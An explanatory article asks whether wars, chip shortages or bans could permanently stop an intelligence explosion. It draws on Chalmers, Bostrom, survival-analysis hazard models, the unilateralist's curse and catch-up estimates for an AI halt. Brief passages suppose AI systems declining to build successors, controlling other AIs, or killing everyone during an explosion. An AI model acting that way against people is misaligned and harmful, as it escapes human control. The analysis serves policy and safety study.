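# Can disasters, shortages or bans block an intelligence explosion permanently?

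## What is a situational defeater of an intelligence explosion?

A situational defeater, a term from the philosopher David Chalmers, is an unfavourable circumstance that keeps people or machines from using a capacity they have to build intelligent systems. Such a circumstance might prevent an intelligence explosion. This is a hypothetical process in which AI systems create more capable AI systems, which do the same in turn, until they reach superintelligence, a level far above the best human minds. Researchers disagree about whether an intelligence explosion can happen, how fast it would run and what might prevent it. Wars fit Chalmers's definition easily, and shortages of computer chips usually do. Government bans fit less easily because they depend on people wanting them.

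The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine by 2000.

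### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's few sentences into an argument with separate premises, so that a doubter would have to say which one fails. He used three labels. AI is artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human. AI+ exceeds the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, stands at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human stands above a mouse. In paraphrase, the argument runs:

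1. People will build AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. Therefore AI++ will exist before too long, absent defeaters.

The time qualifiers are deliberately loose. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. "Before too long" covers all the steps together, so it means roughly within centuries, with an extra century or so of slack. Many advocates at the time spoke of the whole process taking decades. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, though he put the chance of it arriving before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

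Chalmers gives two arguments for the step to AI. The first is that the brain is a machine, which people will eventually be able to emulate closely. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster. He supports the step to AI+ by arguing that most methods of building software can be improved, so whoever finds a learning algorithm that yields a human-level system will probably soon find a better one. Brain emulation is an exception, because copying a brain more faithfully doesn't make it more intelligent, but Chalmers expects fast emulations to help find a method that can be improved.

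The argument for the step to AI++ restates Good's reasoning as an induction. The first AI+ system, AI₁, is more intelligent than its creator by some amount δ. Chalmers assumes a "proportionality thesis", that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the capacity to design intelligent systems. AI₁ can then build an AI₂ that is more intelligent than AI₁ by at least δ, AI₂ can build an AI₃, and so on. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, and superintelligence means a hundredfold increase, 49 generations are enough.

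### Defeaters and structural obstacles

All of this establishes at most that people and their machines *could* produce superintelligence. To conclude that they will, Chalmers relies on the general principle that someone who has the capacity to do something will do it, given sufficient motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances. A defeater is anything that keeps them from doing it. A motivational defeater is a lack of will or a contrary will. A situational defeater is an unfavourable circumstance, and Chalmers's examples are global warfare, a nanotechnological accident and a lack of resources. Either type can arise on the way to AI, from AI to AI+, or from AI+ to AI++. In the later stages, the machines may be the cause, by bringing about a disaster or judging that successors would not be in their interest.

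Chalmers kept the definition narrow for a reason. Had he counted as a defeater anything at all that prevents an explosion, his conclusion would have shrunk to the near-triviality that an explosion will happen unless something prevents it. So he sets apart the cases in which the capacity itself is missing or fails to grow, and calls them structural obstacles. Human intelligence might lie close to the maximum possible. People might be unable to build anything cleverer than themselves. Or returns might diminish: a 10 per cent gain in one generation allows only 5 per cent in the next, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Gains that halve in this way never add up to much more than 21 per cent, however many generations follow. (He also allows for correlation obstacles, where some ability such as programming explodes but the abilities people care about do not rise with it.)

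One way to tell a situational defeater from a structural obstacle is to ask whether an intelligence explosion would go ahead if the world were at peace, supplies were plentiful and people were eager to build. If so, a defeater was holding it back, and if not, the obstacle is structural.

Diminishing returns are the structural obstacle that Chalmers takes most seriously. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that ever-smaller improvements converge on a limit. Chalmers answered in *The Singularity: A Reply* that the induction fixes δ as a minimum gain for every generation, so shrinking gains do not make it invalid. That is correct, but it leaves open whether each system can build one better by δ. Chalmers grants that he has no conclusive argument on this question, and that the prospects for a full explosion may depend largely on it.

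Economists have since put the question in measurable form. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less computation to reach a given level of AI capability. They then use elasticities, meaning the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a one per cent change in another. Let *a* be the elasticity of new algorithmic improvements to the efficiency already achieved, *b* their elasticity to AI capability, and *c* the elasticity of capability to algorithmic efficiency. Progress in algorithms accelerates by itself, with no growth in staff or chips, when

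*a* + *b* × *c* > 1.

The product *b* × *c* represents the loop Good had in mind, in which better algorithms make better AI and better AI finds better algorithms. Good was wrong to say that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, because the sum may be below one. Ideas usually become harder to find as a field advances, which keeps *a* low, and a shortage of chips, data or human judgement can lower *b*. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds the loop in which higher output pays for further research. In its simulation, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere produce a singularity within six years. The two papers share an author, Basil Halperin, and much of their framework, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

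If the sum is below one, then in the simplest version of the model, with constant elasticities, the growth rate falls as algorithms improve, but the algorithms keep improving without limit. This rules out a self-sustaining acceleration but still allows superintelligence at a slower pace. Ruling out superintelligence as well would take a real ceiling, or gains that shrink as fast as those in Chalmers's example.

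### Shortages that may show the capacity was never there

Chalmers lists both disasters and resource limits as situational defeaters, but concedes in a footnote that the distinction is not sharp. A shortage may prevent a capacity from being used, or it may mean that the capacity never existed. For example, a baker without flour can bake in one sense but not in another.

In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues set out in an appendix, both descriptions fit. Capability equals the smaller of *A* and *T*, multiplied by *T*, where *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *T* is the computation that goes into training. Better algorithms raise capability only while *A* is below *T*. After that, capability stays at *T*² until someone adds chips. A civilisation with a fixed stock of chips would reach this limit. One could say that its AI systems lack the capacity to build better successors, in which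 case the third premise of Chalmers's argument is false of them. One could also say that they have the capacity but lack the chips, in which case the premise stands and the shortage is a defeater.

Chalmers says the ambiguity will not matter much for his purposes, and he is right, because his argument is conditional. Whether the block is permanent depends more on whether the shortage can end. However we classify the shortage, it is temporary if more chips can be obtained and permanent if the necessary energy or material never can be. Chalmers observes that most feedback loops in nature die down because they lack resources such as energy. He expects foreseeable energy supplies to suffice for many generations of AI+, and those systems to find further ways of exploiting energy, but he offers no calculation for either expectation.

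### Two readings of "prevention"

Chalmers classes active prevention, by legal, financial or military means, as a motivational defeater, alongside disinclination. This makes sense if the agent is humanity as a whole, which is able to build superintelligence but decides that it would be bad and stops the research. In his later reply, he shortens the list of motivational defeaters to lack of interest and a decision not to create successors, leaving out prevention.

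From the position of a single would-be builder, such as a company whose government has cut off its supply of chips, the defeater is situational by Chalmers's own principle about capacities. The company wants to go ahead and knows how, but lacks favourable circumstances. In a small example from the United States, Cunningham and colleagues, citing *The Economist*, report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The opposition reflected what residents wanted, but for the developers it was a circumstance, much as a flood or a missing power line would have been.

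Both readings are legitimate, but they differ in how the obstacle can end. Disinclination ends when someone able to build changes their mind. Prevention can end in a similar way, if the people enforcing it lose interest, but it can also fail while they are still determined, because they run out of money, lose a war or miss a hidden project. The builder they are restraining also still has a motive to try. Chalmers thinks it "entirely possible" that people will actively prevent the development of AI or AI+, but "not obvious that such prevention could be successful indefinitely". Apart from some remarks on military rivalry, he says little more about this doubt.

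He regards defeaters as a more serious threat to the explosion than structural or correlation obstacles, and motivational defeaters as the most likely sort. That ranking depends on counting every ban and every act of enforcement as motivational. If these counted as situational instead, it would no longer be clear which sort is more likely. Among his commentators, McDermott and the writer Pamela McCorduck thought structural obstacles more likely, while the AI researcher Murray Shanahan entertained motivational ones, according to Awret's *Introduction* to the journal symposium on the article (2012).

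### No explosion soon, none for centuries, none ever

Chalmers concludes that superintelligence will come *absent defeaters*, so a defeater such as a nuclear war would not refute him. In the symposium, the philosopher Jesse Prinz suggested that humanity may well destroy itself first, through disease, environmental damage or weapons. "Perhaps so, perhaps not", Chalmers answered, and said that he was happy enough with the limited conclusion.

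Defeaters start to matter when someone drops the "absent defeaters" clause and predicts outright that there *will* be superintelligence. Someone can deny that prediction by claiming, from weakest to strongest, that there will be no explosion soon, none within some centuries, or none ever. Suppose a war in 2040 sets chipmaking back by 150 years, and nothing else stands in the way. Then no explosion happens soon, and anyone who predicted one by 2100 was wrong. The war does not settle whether an explosion happens within some centuries, since chipmaking would recover around 2190, with much of that period left. It gives almost no support to the claim that one never happens, because Chalmers's premises would apply again in 2190 to whoever could then build AI.

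Unlike the weaker claims, the claim that there will never be an intelligence explosion requires a permanent block. A permanent block is an obstacle, or an unbroken series of obstacles, after which no intelligence explosion ever occurs. People easily confuse these claims because they say "this will stop it" about a war or a treaty whether they mean for ten years or forever. Chalmers's timeframe encourages the confusion because his conclusion covers only the next few centuries. An obstacle that outlasted them would defeat the unqualified version of everything he predicts, even if it only postponed an explosion.

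### AI-driven AI research in late 2026

A defeater can hold back only a capacity that exists, and by late 2026 AI systems did a growing share of AI research but could not yet carry it on alone. Cunningham and colleagues estimate, from rough data, a threshold for the process to sustain its own acceleration: each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite score of AI performance, must make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain from using Claude, its AI model, which is about 9 per cent a point when spread over the 16 points that the models had gained since February 2025. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is too high, but they also think the return per point is rising. In a July note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, two of them had called the calibration "very loose" and declined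 to rule out an extended, rapid acceleration. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey from the end of September, likewise finds that existing studies do not establish reliably accelerating self-improvement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23 per cent in March. According to *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*, a Romanian news report by Știrile ProTV, an eleven-week METR evaluation found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before, and attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI, with much uncertainty. The process could still be below the threshold, which concerns acceleration without any growth in staff or chips. Speed alone is also a poor guide, because in the model of *Recursive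 Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), rapid progress can occur without self-amplification, and self-amplification can begin before any acceleration is visible. According to the *Technical primer* that Britain's AI Security Institute published on 30 November, people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

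## Why does a temporary obstacle only postpone the explosion?

A temporary obstacle only postpones an intelligence explosion because the explosion has to happen just once, while a permanent block has to prevent it at every time. Suppose a ban on advanced AI holds for 80 years, lapses for five and then returns. If someone completes an explosion during those five years, the ban's return comes too late. If no one does, the next lapse will pose the same danger. No number of years without an explosion would disprove the prediction that one will happen "some day", though a single explosion would confirm it.

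An obstacle blocks an intelligence explosion permanently only if it holds at all later times and for every actor that could otherwise proceed.

Chalmers considers a stronger version of the point, which a believer in the explosion might raise against motivational defeaters. On this version, a single AI+ that greatly values creating greater AI+ makes the explosion inevitable. Chalmers grants that this may well be correct if that system is the first AI+. If other AI+ systems exist before it, they may control it and prevent it from creating AI++. The explosion requires the whole process to run to its end once, and one willing AI+ can't always ensure that.

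### What has to outlast the obstacle

An intelligence explosion can resume after an obstacle lifts only if somebody, human or machine, is still around to carry it on. They must know how to build AI or have some way to regain that knowledge, and they need a motive and resources, chiefly chips and the energy to make and run them. The imagined war of 2040 left all of these intact or recoverable, so it only postponed an explosion.

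If one of these conditions disappears permanently, the explosion is prevented rather than postponed. But each of them is hard to lose permanently. A society that forgets how to make chips can work it out again, because the physics hasn't changed, though after a collapse this could take a long time. Motives can come back too, since each generation forms its own. Some resources can run out permanently, but a substitute may replace them.

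### The technological completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a general reason to expect delayed technologies to arrive eventually. His "Technological Completion Conjecture" is that, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will obtain every important basic capability that some technology could give them within physical laws and material constraints.

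Bostrom compares research effort to sand poured into a large box, which represents all obtainable capabilities. Where the sand is poured determines which piles rise first, but the whole box fills if the pouring continues. This is because general progress makes neglected technologies easier to develop. Instruments and understanding improve until a tiny effort is enough to develop something that once would have taken a large programme. A ban on AI research would face this problem if work on neuroscience, mathematics and ordinary computing continued, because any of them might make AI easier to build.

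He calls it a conjecture because it could be false in two ways. One is that some capability might be so difficult that people never reach it, even with unlimited time. A long series of hard steps would only delay people, as long as each step is feasible. The capability would have to be one that people cannot split into feasible steps, such as a hugely complex system that tolerates no errors and that nobody can test in parts.

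The other possibility is that people could develop a technology but never do, even though research continues in every other field. A permanent ban on AI alone would be such a case, so anyone who cites the conjecture to show that the ban must fail is assuming what they need to prove. The reasoning behind the conjecture, that building AI gets easier while the ban stands, is still a reason to doubt that the ban would last, but it shows only that pressure on the ban would rise, not that the ban must fail.

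The conjecture would not apply if technological development stopped altogether, through a collapse without recovery or a general renunciation of science. It also concerns only what people are able to do. Bostrom notes that obtaining a capability does not imply that anyone will use it. Even if people had the capacity to build superintelligence, what Chalmers calls a defeater could still keep everyone from exercising it.

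Bostrom asks those who doubt that a technology will arrive whether they doubt that it is feasible or only that it will arrive within some period, such as 50, 200 or 10,000 years. He also asks those who expect humanity to give up technological development by choice how that policy would last for tens of thousands of years. The conjecture can't be used to answer these questions because it contains no dates or probabilities.

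### A block's chance of holding

Survival analysis, which statisticians use to study the lifetimes of patients and machines, also works for blocks. Let *T* be the time at which a block fails, meaning that an explosion occurs. A treaty that expires has therefore not failed if another immediately replaces it. The survival function *S*(*t*) is the probability that the block still holds at time *t*. The hazard rate λ(*t*) is the chance per unit of time that the block fails at *t*, given that it has held until then.

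Over a very short interval d*t*, a block that has held so far fails with probability λ(*t*) d*t*. Its chance of still holding at the end of the interval is therefore

*S*(*t* + d*t*) = *S*(*t*) × (1 − λ(*t*) d*t*).

Rearranging gives d*S*/d*t* = −λ(*t*) *S*(*t*), and dividing both sides by *S*(*t*) gives d(ln *S*)/d*t* = −λ(*t*). The block is in place at the start, so *S*(0) = 1 and ln *S*(0) = 0. Adding up the changes from 0 to *t* then yields

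*S*(*t*) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ λ(*u*) d*u*).

The integral is the total hazard up to time *t*, which the philosopher Toby Ord (2023) describes in *The Lindy Effect* as the area under the hazard curve. The overall risk depends only on this area, so ten years at 10 per cent a year are as dangerous as a hundred years at 1 per cent.

With a constant hazard, the area is the rate multiplied by the time. At 1 per cent a year, the area after a century is 1, and the chance that the block is still holding is e⁻¹, or 37 per cent. After a millennium the area is 10 and the chance is about one in 22,000. If better enforcement cuts the hazard to 0.1 per cent a year, these periods become ten times as long, so the block has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a millennium and about a one in 22,000 chance of lasting ten millennia.

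Under a constant hazard, a block that has held for 500 years is no more likely to hold for another 50 than one that began yesterday. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) notes that only the survival function for a constant hazard has this property. *Survival Strategies* (2008) points out that if the yearly chance of survival is constant and below one, the probability of surviving for ever is zero, so such a block will eventually end.

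### When a block can last for ever

The chance that a block holds for ever is the limit of *S*(*t*) as *t* grows. It is above zero if the total hazard over all time is finite, and zero otherwise. Textbook definitions can obscure this because they usually require *S*(*t*) to fall to zero eventually, which would make every block temporary by definition. Ord notes that one can drop this requirement, and that an object whose total hazard stays bounded then has a nonzero chance of lasting for ever.

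Suppose the hazard of a block failing starts at 2 per cent a year and each year is 1 per cent smaller than the year before, falling to 1.98 per cent, then about 1.96. The yearly hazards add up to 0.02 / 0.01 = 2, so the block's chance of holding for ever is e⁻², or about 13.5 per cent, even though the hazard never reaches zero. *Survival Strategies* converts such a sequence into "years at risk", the number of years at the initial hazard that would be as dangerous as the whole sequence. If each year's hazard is a fraction *b* of the last, that number is 1/(1 − *b*). Here *b* is 0.99, so the block's entire future is as dangerous as 100 years at 2 per cent.

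A block whose hazard keeps falling is still certain to end eventually if the hazard falls too slowly. For example, a block that has already held for 50 years might have a hazard of one divided by its age in years, which is 2 per cent at 50, 1 per cent at 100 and 0.1 per cent at 1,000. Its cumulative hazard is the area under 1/*t*, which grows like the logarithm of *t*, ever more slowly but without limit. The chance that this block reaches age *t* is 50/*t*, so it has an even chance of reaching 100, a 10 per cent chance of reaching 500, and no chance of lasting for ever.

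| Hazard rate | Holds 100 more years | 1,000 more | 10,000 more | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 1% a year | 37% | 0.005% | almost 0 | 0 |
| Constant, 0.1% a year | 90% | 37% | 0.005% | 0 |
| 2% at first, shrinking by 1% a year | 28% | 13.5% | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| 1/age, from 2% at age 50 | 33% | 4.8% | 0.5% | 0 |

Both falling hazards start at 2 per cent, and for about the first 275 years the 1/age block is more likely than the other to survive. Anyone who watched many blocks of both kinds for two centuries would therefore wrongly pick the 1/age kind as permanent. A small change in the distant hazards is enough to make permanence possible for that kind. If its hazard instead fell as 1/age², again from 2 per cent at age 50, the total hazard over all future years would be 1 and the block would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting for ever.

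Bostrom reaches the same condition by imagining a civilisation that endlessly collapses and recovers. He supposes that each cycle has some chance of breaking the pattern, through extinction or a leap to a far more advanced state. Unless that chance converges to zero quickly enough, he writes, the pattern ends with probability one.

### What a long record is evidence of

The 1/age hazard comes up naturally when people judge an institution by how long it has lasted. The Lindy effect is the tendency of things with longer pasts to have longer futures. Lifetimes that follow a Pareto distribution, a kind of power law, show this effect. Their hazard is a constant divided by age *t* (Cook, 2012, *The Lindy effect*). When the constant is 1, the hazard is 1/age and a thing's median remaining life equals its present age.

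It might seem that only things that grow sturdier with age could behave like this. Ord shows that ignorance is enough. Suppose a ban has a constant hazard *k*, but nobody knows what it is, and every value between zero and some maximum *K* is equally likely. For each *k* the chance of lasting until *t* is e^(−*kt*). The average over all the values is

*S*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*Kt*)) / (*Kt*).

As *t* grows, the exponential term approaches zero and *S*(*t*) approaches 1/(*Kt*), which again corresponds to a hazard of 1/*t*. With *K* at 2 per cent a year, the ban has a 43 per cent chance of lasting a century and a 5 per cent chance of lasting a millennium. If we knew for certain that the hazard was 1 per cent, the average of the possible values, the chance of the ban lasting a millennium would be about a thousand times smaller. Bans with high hazards tend to fail early, so a ban's survival is evidence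 that its hazard is low. Ord calls this an evidential increase in robustness without a causal one.

Some evidence suggests that a thing's age is a fair guide to how much longer it will last when little else is known. Ord reports that the physicist Richard Gott, visiting the Berlin Wall in 1969, used its age to predict that it would stand for between 2.66 and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later. A single case is weak evidence, but Gott later applied the method to the 313 world leaders in power on the day his paper appeared. About 94 per cent of them left office within the range he had given at 95 per cent confidence. As Ord acknowledges, the method has an obvious weakness because it relies on knowing almost nothing about the thing in question.

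If a ban on AI had held for 50 years, it would be reasonable to give it better prospects than a new one, but that wouldn't mean the ban was getting stronger. Ord finds that this pattern, known as the Lindy effect, can appear even when the true hazard rises as a power of time, provided that its scale is uncertain. (If the hazard rises exponentially, the effect disappears.) A rising hazard is quite possible for a ban on AI because, as Bostrom argues, general progress makes neglected technologies easier to develop. The ban could then be weakening while its long record made people more confident in it.

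If the hazard is uncertain, a block can last for ever only if there is some real probability that the hazard is exactly zero, or that it falls fast enough for its total over time to stay finite. If you think there is a 5 per cent chance that a ban cannot fail, you should give it at least a 5 per cent chance of lasting for ever. It isn't enough to think that the hazard may be very small, because any constant hazard above zero adds up to an infinite total, which means the ban eventually fails. The hazard is exactly zero only if something the explosion needs is gone for good or the enforcement cannot fail.

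### Extinction may come first

These calculations leave out another way in which a world without an explosion can end. If humanity dies out, and leaves no machines able to continue the work, the block is permanent. "If humanity goes extinct, it stays extinct", as Bostrom puts it. Extinction and the explosion are what statisticians call competing risks, because whichever happens first rules out the other. (If machines kill everyone in the course of an explosion, the explosion has come first.)

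Suppose an explosion breaks through the block at a rate of 1 per cent a year, and extinction from other causes has a rate of 0.1 per cent, both constant. The chance that neither has happened by time *t* is e^(−0.011*t*). The chance that the explosion arrives first, during a short interval around *t*, is this figure multiplied by 0.01 d*t*. Adding up over all time gives

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.001) = 10/11,

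or about 91 per cent. Extinction comes first in the remaining 9 per cent of cases. With a constant hazard, then, it is certain that the block gives way eventually only if someone is certain to be there when it does.

The same calculation shows what stricter enforcement could achieve. If it cut the explosion's rate to 0.1 per cent a year, an explosion and extinction would be equally likely to come first. At 0.01 per cent, extinction would come first 91 per cent of the time. The average wait for one or the other would grow from 91 years to 500 and then to 909, and many people would consider the extra time well worth having. But as long as both rates stay constant, stricter enforcement makes extinction more likely to come first and gives humanity no chance of surviving for ever without an explosion.

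The two rates may change over time, and they may not be independent. A world war could wreck chip factories and make extinction more likely. Peace and good government might lower both rates.

### Does "eventually" follow, and does it matter?

An event can have some chance of happening every year and still never happen. With the shrinking hazard, a ban could fail in any year, yet there is a 13.5 per cent chance that it never does. It is just as easy to assume wrongly that nuclear war must happen eventually because it could happen in any year. In *Is Nuclear War Inevitable?*, the political scientist Joseph Nye (2022) describes its likelihood as a matter of both independent and interdependent probabilities. Coin tosses are independent, so a run of heads does not change the odds on the next toss. What happens in one year of a ban is more likely to affect later years. Inspectors who catch one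 secret project may learn how to catch the next, and would-be builders may learn from the same case how to hide.

The survival formula allows for this, since λ(*t*) is the chance of failure given everything that has gone before. The formula doesn't determine which way the hazard will move, so the argument doesn't prove that a permanent block is impossible. But anyone who expects one needs to explain why the hazard would keep falling indefinitely, and fast enough. Good enforcement in the first few decades wouldn't explain that. Bostrom suggests one possible explanation, a very stable political system with greatly increased powers of surveillance and population control, which for some reason prefers to keep things as they are.

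Another objection is that a block that must eventually fail could still last so long that its failure doesn't matter in practice. If the chance of failure is a constant 0.001 per cent a year, a block has an even chance of lasting about 69,000 years, roughly a third of the time our species has existed. Such a block is mathematically temporary, but nobody alive today would have reason to treat it that way. Besides, if humanity will last only a limited time, a block needs to hold only that long, and the total chance of failure over that period can be small even if the annual chance is constant.

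This objection seems right, and it makes the requirement measurable. To have a 90 per cent chance of holding throughout a given period, a block needs a total hazard of about 0.1 over that period. That is an average of about 0.001 per cent a year over 10,000 years, or about 0.00001 per cent a year over a million years. These targets are finite, but they are far stricter than the 1 per cent a year that might count as success for a treaty meant to last a few decades.

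### The parallel with human survival

Almost the same arithmetic applies to the risk of human extinction, with humanity's survival in place of a block's. David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023) begins with a model in which the risk *r* is the same in every century, so the expected future lasts (1 − *r*)/*r* centuries. That is four centuries at a risk of 20 per cent and 999 at 0.1 per cent. People who think the present risk is high but hope for a very long future must therefore believe that the risk will drop. Thorstad calls this the "time of perils" hypothesis, after a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan.

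Thorstad finds that the time of perils hypothesis makes the future long, and reducing present risk enormously valuable, only if the perilous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. He assumes a risk of 20 per cent a century during the perils and calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth. If the perils last two centuries and the later risk is 0.1 per cent a century, the cut is worth about 16 times as much as the present century of human life. If the perils last 50 centuries, it is worth only a tenth as much as the present century. He compares someone who faces a 20 per cent daily chance of dying for a weekend with someone who faces it for a year. Only the first person has much chance of living a long life afterwards.

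The same comparison applies to a ban that is fragile at first and hard to break later. If the ban has a 20 per cent chance of failing in each fragile century, it has a 64 per cent chance of surviving two such centuries, but only about a 1 in 70,000 chance of surviving 50. Even then, a small constant risk of failure afterwards would eventually end it. A block can last a very long time, like a very long human future, only if the risk falls soon and stays low, and it can last for ever only if the risk keeps falling.

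*High risk, low reward* also examines a 2020 model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which the risk can keep falling. The model assumes that as people grow richer, they care less about extra consumption and have more to lose in a catastrophe. If society divides its resources optimally, it therefore spends more and more on safety. Under some conditions, extinction risk then falls exponentially towards zero, leaving a real chance that humanity survives for billions of years.

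Thorstad considers this among the best arguments for the time of perils hypothesis, but he doubts its assumptions. In the model, consumption drives the risk, whereas the people most worried about extinction mainly blame advances in technology. Countries are also unlikely to spend the optimal amount on safety, because it benefits all of them and each would rather let the others pay. Both doubts apply to a ban on AI. Technological progress would tend to make the ban easier to evade, and every government would have some reason to let the others pay for the inspectors. Neither growing wealth nor the passage of time alone gives much reason to expect the hazard to keep shrinking fast enough for ever, although such a decline is easy to write down mathematically.

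## Why must the obstacle stop every actor?

An obstacle must stop every actor because one actor is enough to cause an intelligence explosion. If nine governments keep a ban and a tenth completes an explosion, the ban has failed for all of them. The chance that an obstacle fails in a given year is therefore the chance that at least one actor gets past it, which can be high even when each actor is very unlikely to do so.

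### Adding the hazards

Suppose a halt covers ten actors, which might be states or companies. Each has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of a breakout, meaning an advance in AI despite the halt, and any breakout leads to an explosion. The chance that a single actor has held back until year *t* is e^(−0.001*t*). If the ten are independent, the chance that all of them have held back is

*S*(*t*) = (e^(−0.001*t*))¹⁰ = e^(−0.01*t*).

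If ten actors each have a 0.1 per cent risk of a breakout per year, and the risks are independent, their combined risk is about 1 per cent a year. The chance of a century without a breakout falls from 90 per cent for one actor to 37 per cent for ten.

Perfect control over a few actors helps less than one might expect. If enforcement makes a breakout impossible for two of the ten actors but does nothing about the other eight, the chance of getting through the century without a breakout rises only to 45 per cent. Bringing it back to 90 per cent would require cutting every actor's hazard to 0.01 per cent a year.

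In practice the hazards will differ, and the least restrained actor will add the most to the total. If nine actors each have a hazard of 0.01 per cent and the tenth has 0.5 per cent, the total is 0.59 per cent. Better inspections of the first nine could lower that total by at most 0.09 percentage points.

The number of actors also affects whether a block can last for ever. If a block's hazard shrinks by 1 per cent each year, its total hazard is finite, so it has some chance of being permanent. But if each actor's hazard shrinks at this rate while the number of actors grows by 2 per cent a year, the combined hazard rises by about 1 per cent a year, and the block is certain to fail eventually.

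### Actors who depend on one another

The figure of 37 per cent assumes that the actors break out independently, which isn't true if they share enforcement. Suppose a single inspectorate restrains all ten actors and has a 0.1 per cent chance of collapsing each year, and that all ten break out if and only if it collapses. Each actor's hazard is still 0.1 per cent a year, but the chance of a century without a breakout is back to 90 per cent because the actors can only break out together.

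Most real arrangements would fall between these cases. With a shared inspectorate, a failure is less likely than with ten separate ones, but harder to repair. If one of ten separate national bans lapses, the other nine governments can press the tenth to stop before it finishes, whereas the collapse of a common system leaves all ten free to proceed at once, each with reason to fear that the others have already started.

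Restraint may also move a hazard without removing it. If a ban in one country drives its researchers to another, the hazard falls in the first country and rises in the second, and the total may hardly change.

A shared disaster, such as a world war that wrecks chipmaking everywhere, can stop every actor at once, but the block lasts only until the first one can proceed. If each of ten regions independently has a 1% chance of recovering each year, a given region takes 100 years on average, but the first recovery comes after about ten. Regions that depend on one another for parts and machinery would recover closer together, which would make the wait for the first recovery longer.

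### Actors who judge the risk differently

Even actors who all want the best for humanity may disagree about whether superintelligence is safe to build. Suppose it isn't, and ten actors study the question independently, each with a 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it is. The chance that at least one of them is wrong is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. With 50 actors, it is about 92 per cent. Bostrom and the philosophers Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member in effect decides for everyone, and is also the most likely to have overestimated the benefits.

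Their remedy is for each member to give more weight to the judgement of the group. An actor who finds that nine others with the same evidence have all declined to build has a reason to doubt its own estimate. This could lower the risk a good deal, but only if the optimists accept it, and they are the ones who think they see something that the others have missed. (The errors may also be less independent than in the example, since everyone reads much of the same research. That makes it less likely that somebody errs, and more likely that many err together.)

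Published estimates of the danger differ widely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) collects several. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio put the probability of catastrophe at 20 per cent. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 38 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task.

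Amodei's company builds advanced AI despite his estimate, so the curse can't be the whole explanation. Some actors go ahead because they expect others to do so anyway. Scher and colleagues report that Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has given this reason for taking part. Such an actor may judge the danger correctly and still proceed. A permanent block fails whether whoever breaks it was mistaken, selfish or resigned, and even if building superintelligence turns out to be safe.

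### How long a halt by the leaders lasts

A halt that covers only the leading actors lasts until another actor catches up and sets off an intelligence explosion. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligence as likely to cause human extinction and wants governments to halt work on it. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next closest actor would likely catch up in a couple of years. These are rough estimates, and they add that nobody knows how long it would take to get from the current frontier to superintelligence.

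They still think a committed American-Chinese coalition could bring in or suppress nearly every other developer. But that would be a global halt led by the two countries, which they distinguish from an agreement that binds only those two.

Six months might sound like a simple countdown, in which a country with a six-month lead can stop for six months. The economist Li Gan shows why a halted leader may stay ahead for longer. In the model of Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower makes progress in two ways. Its own research closes the gap by a fixed amount *a* each month. Diffusion, the spread of the leader's ideas, closes a share δ of whatever gap is left. Once the leader halts, the gap *G* therefore changes at the rate

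d*G*/d*t* = −(*a* + δ*G*).

The solution is

*G*(*t*) = (*G*₀ + *a*/δ) e^(−δ*t*) − *a*/δ,

where *G*₀ is the gap at the moment of the halt. The follower draws level when *G* is zero, which happens when e^(δ*t*) = 1 + δ*G*₀/*a*. Let *u* stand for δ*G*₀/*a*, the ratio of diffusion to own research at the start. Taking logarithms gives the catch-up time:

*T*\* = ln(1 + *u*) / δ.

For example, suppose the gap is 100 units, δ is 13.3 per cent a month and *a* is 3.4 units a month. The follower's monthly progress then changes as follows.

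| Gap left | From diffusion | From own research | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.3 | 3.4 | 16.7 |
| 50 | 6.7 | 3.4 | 10.1 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 3.4 | 4.7 |

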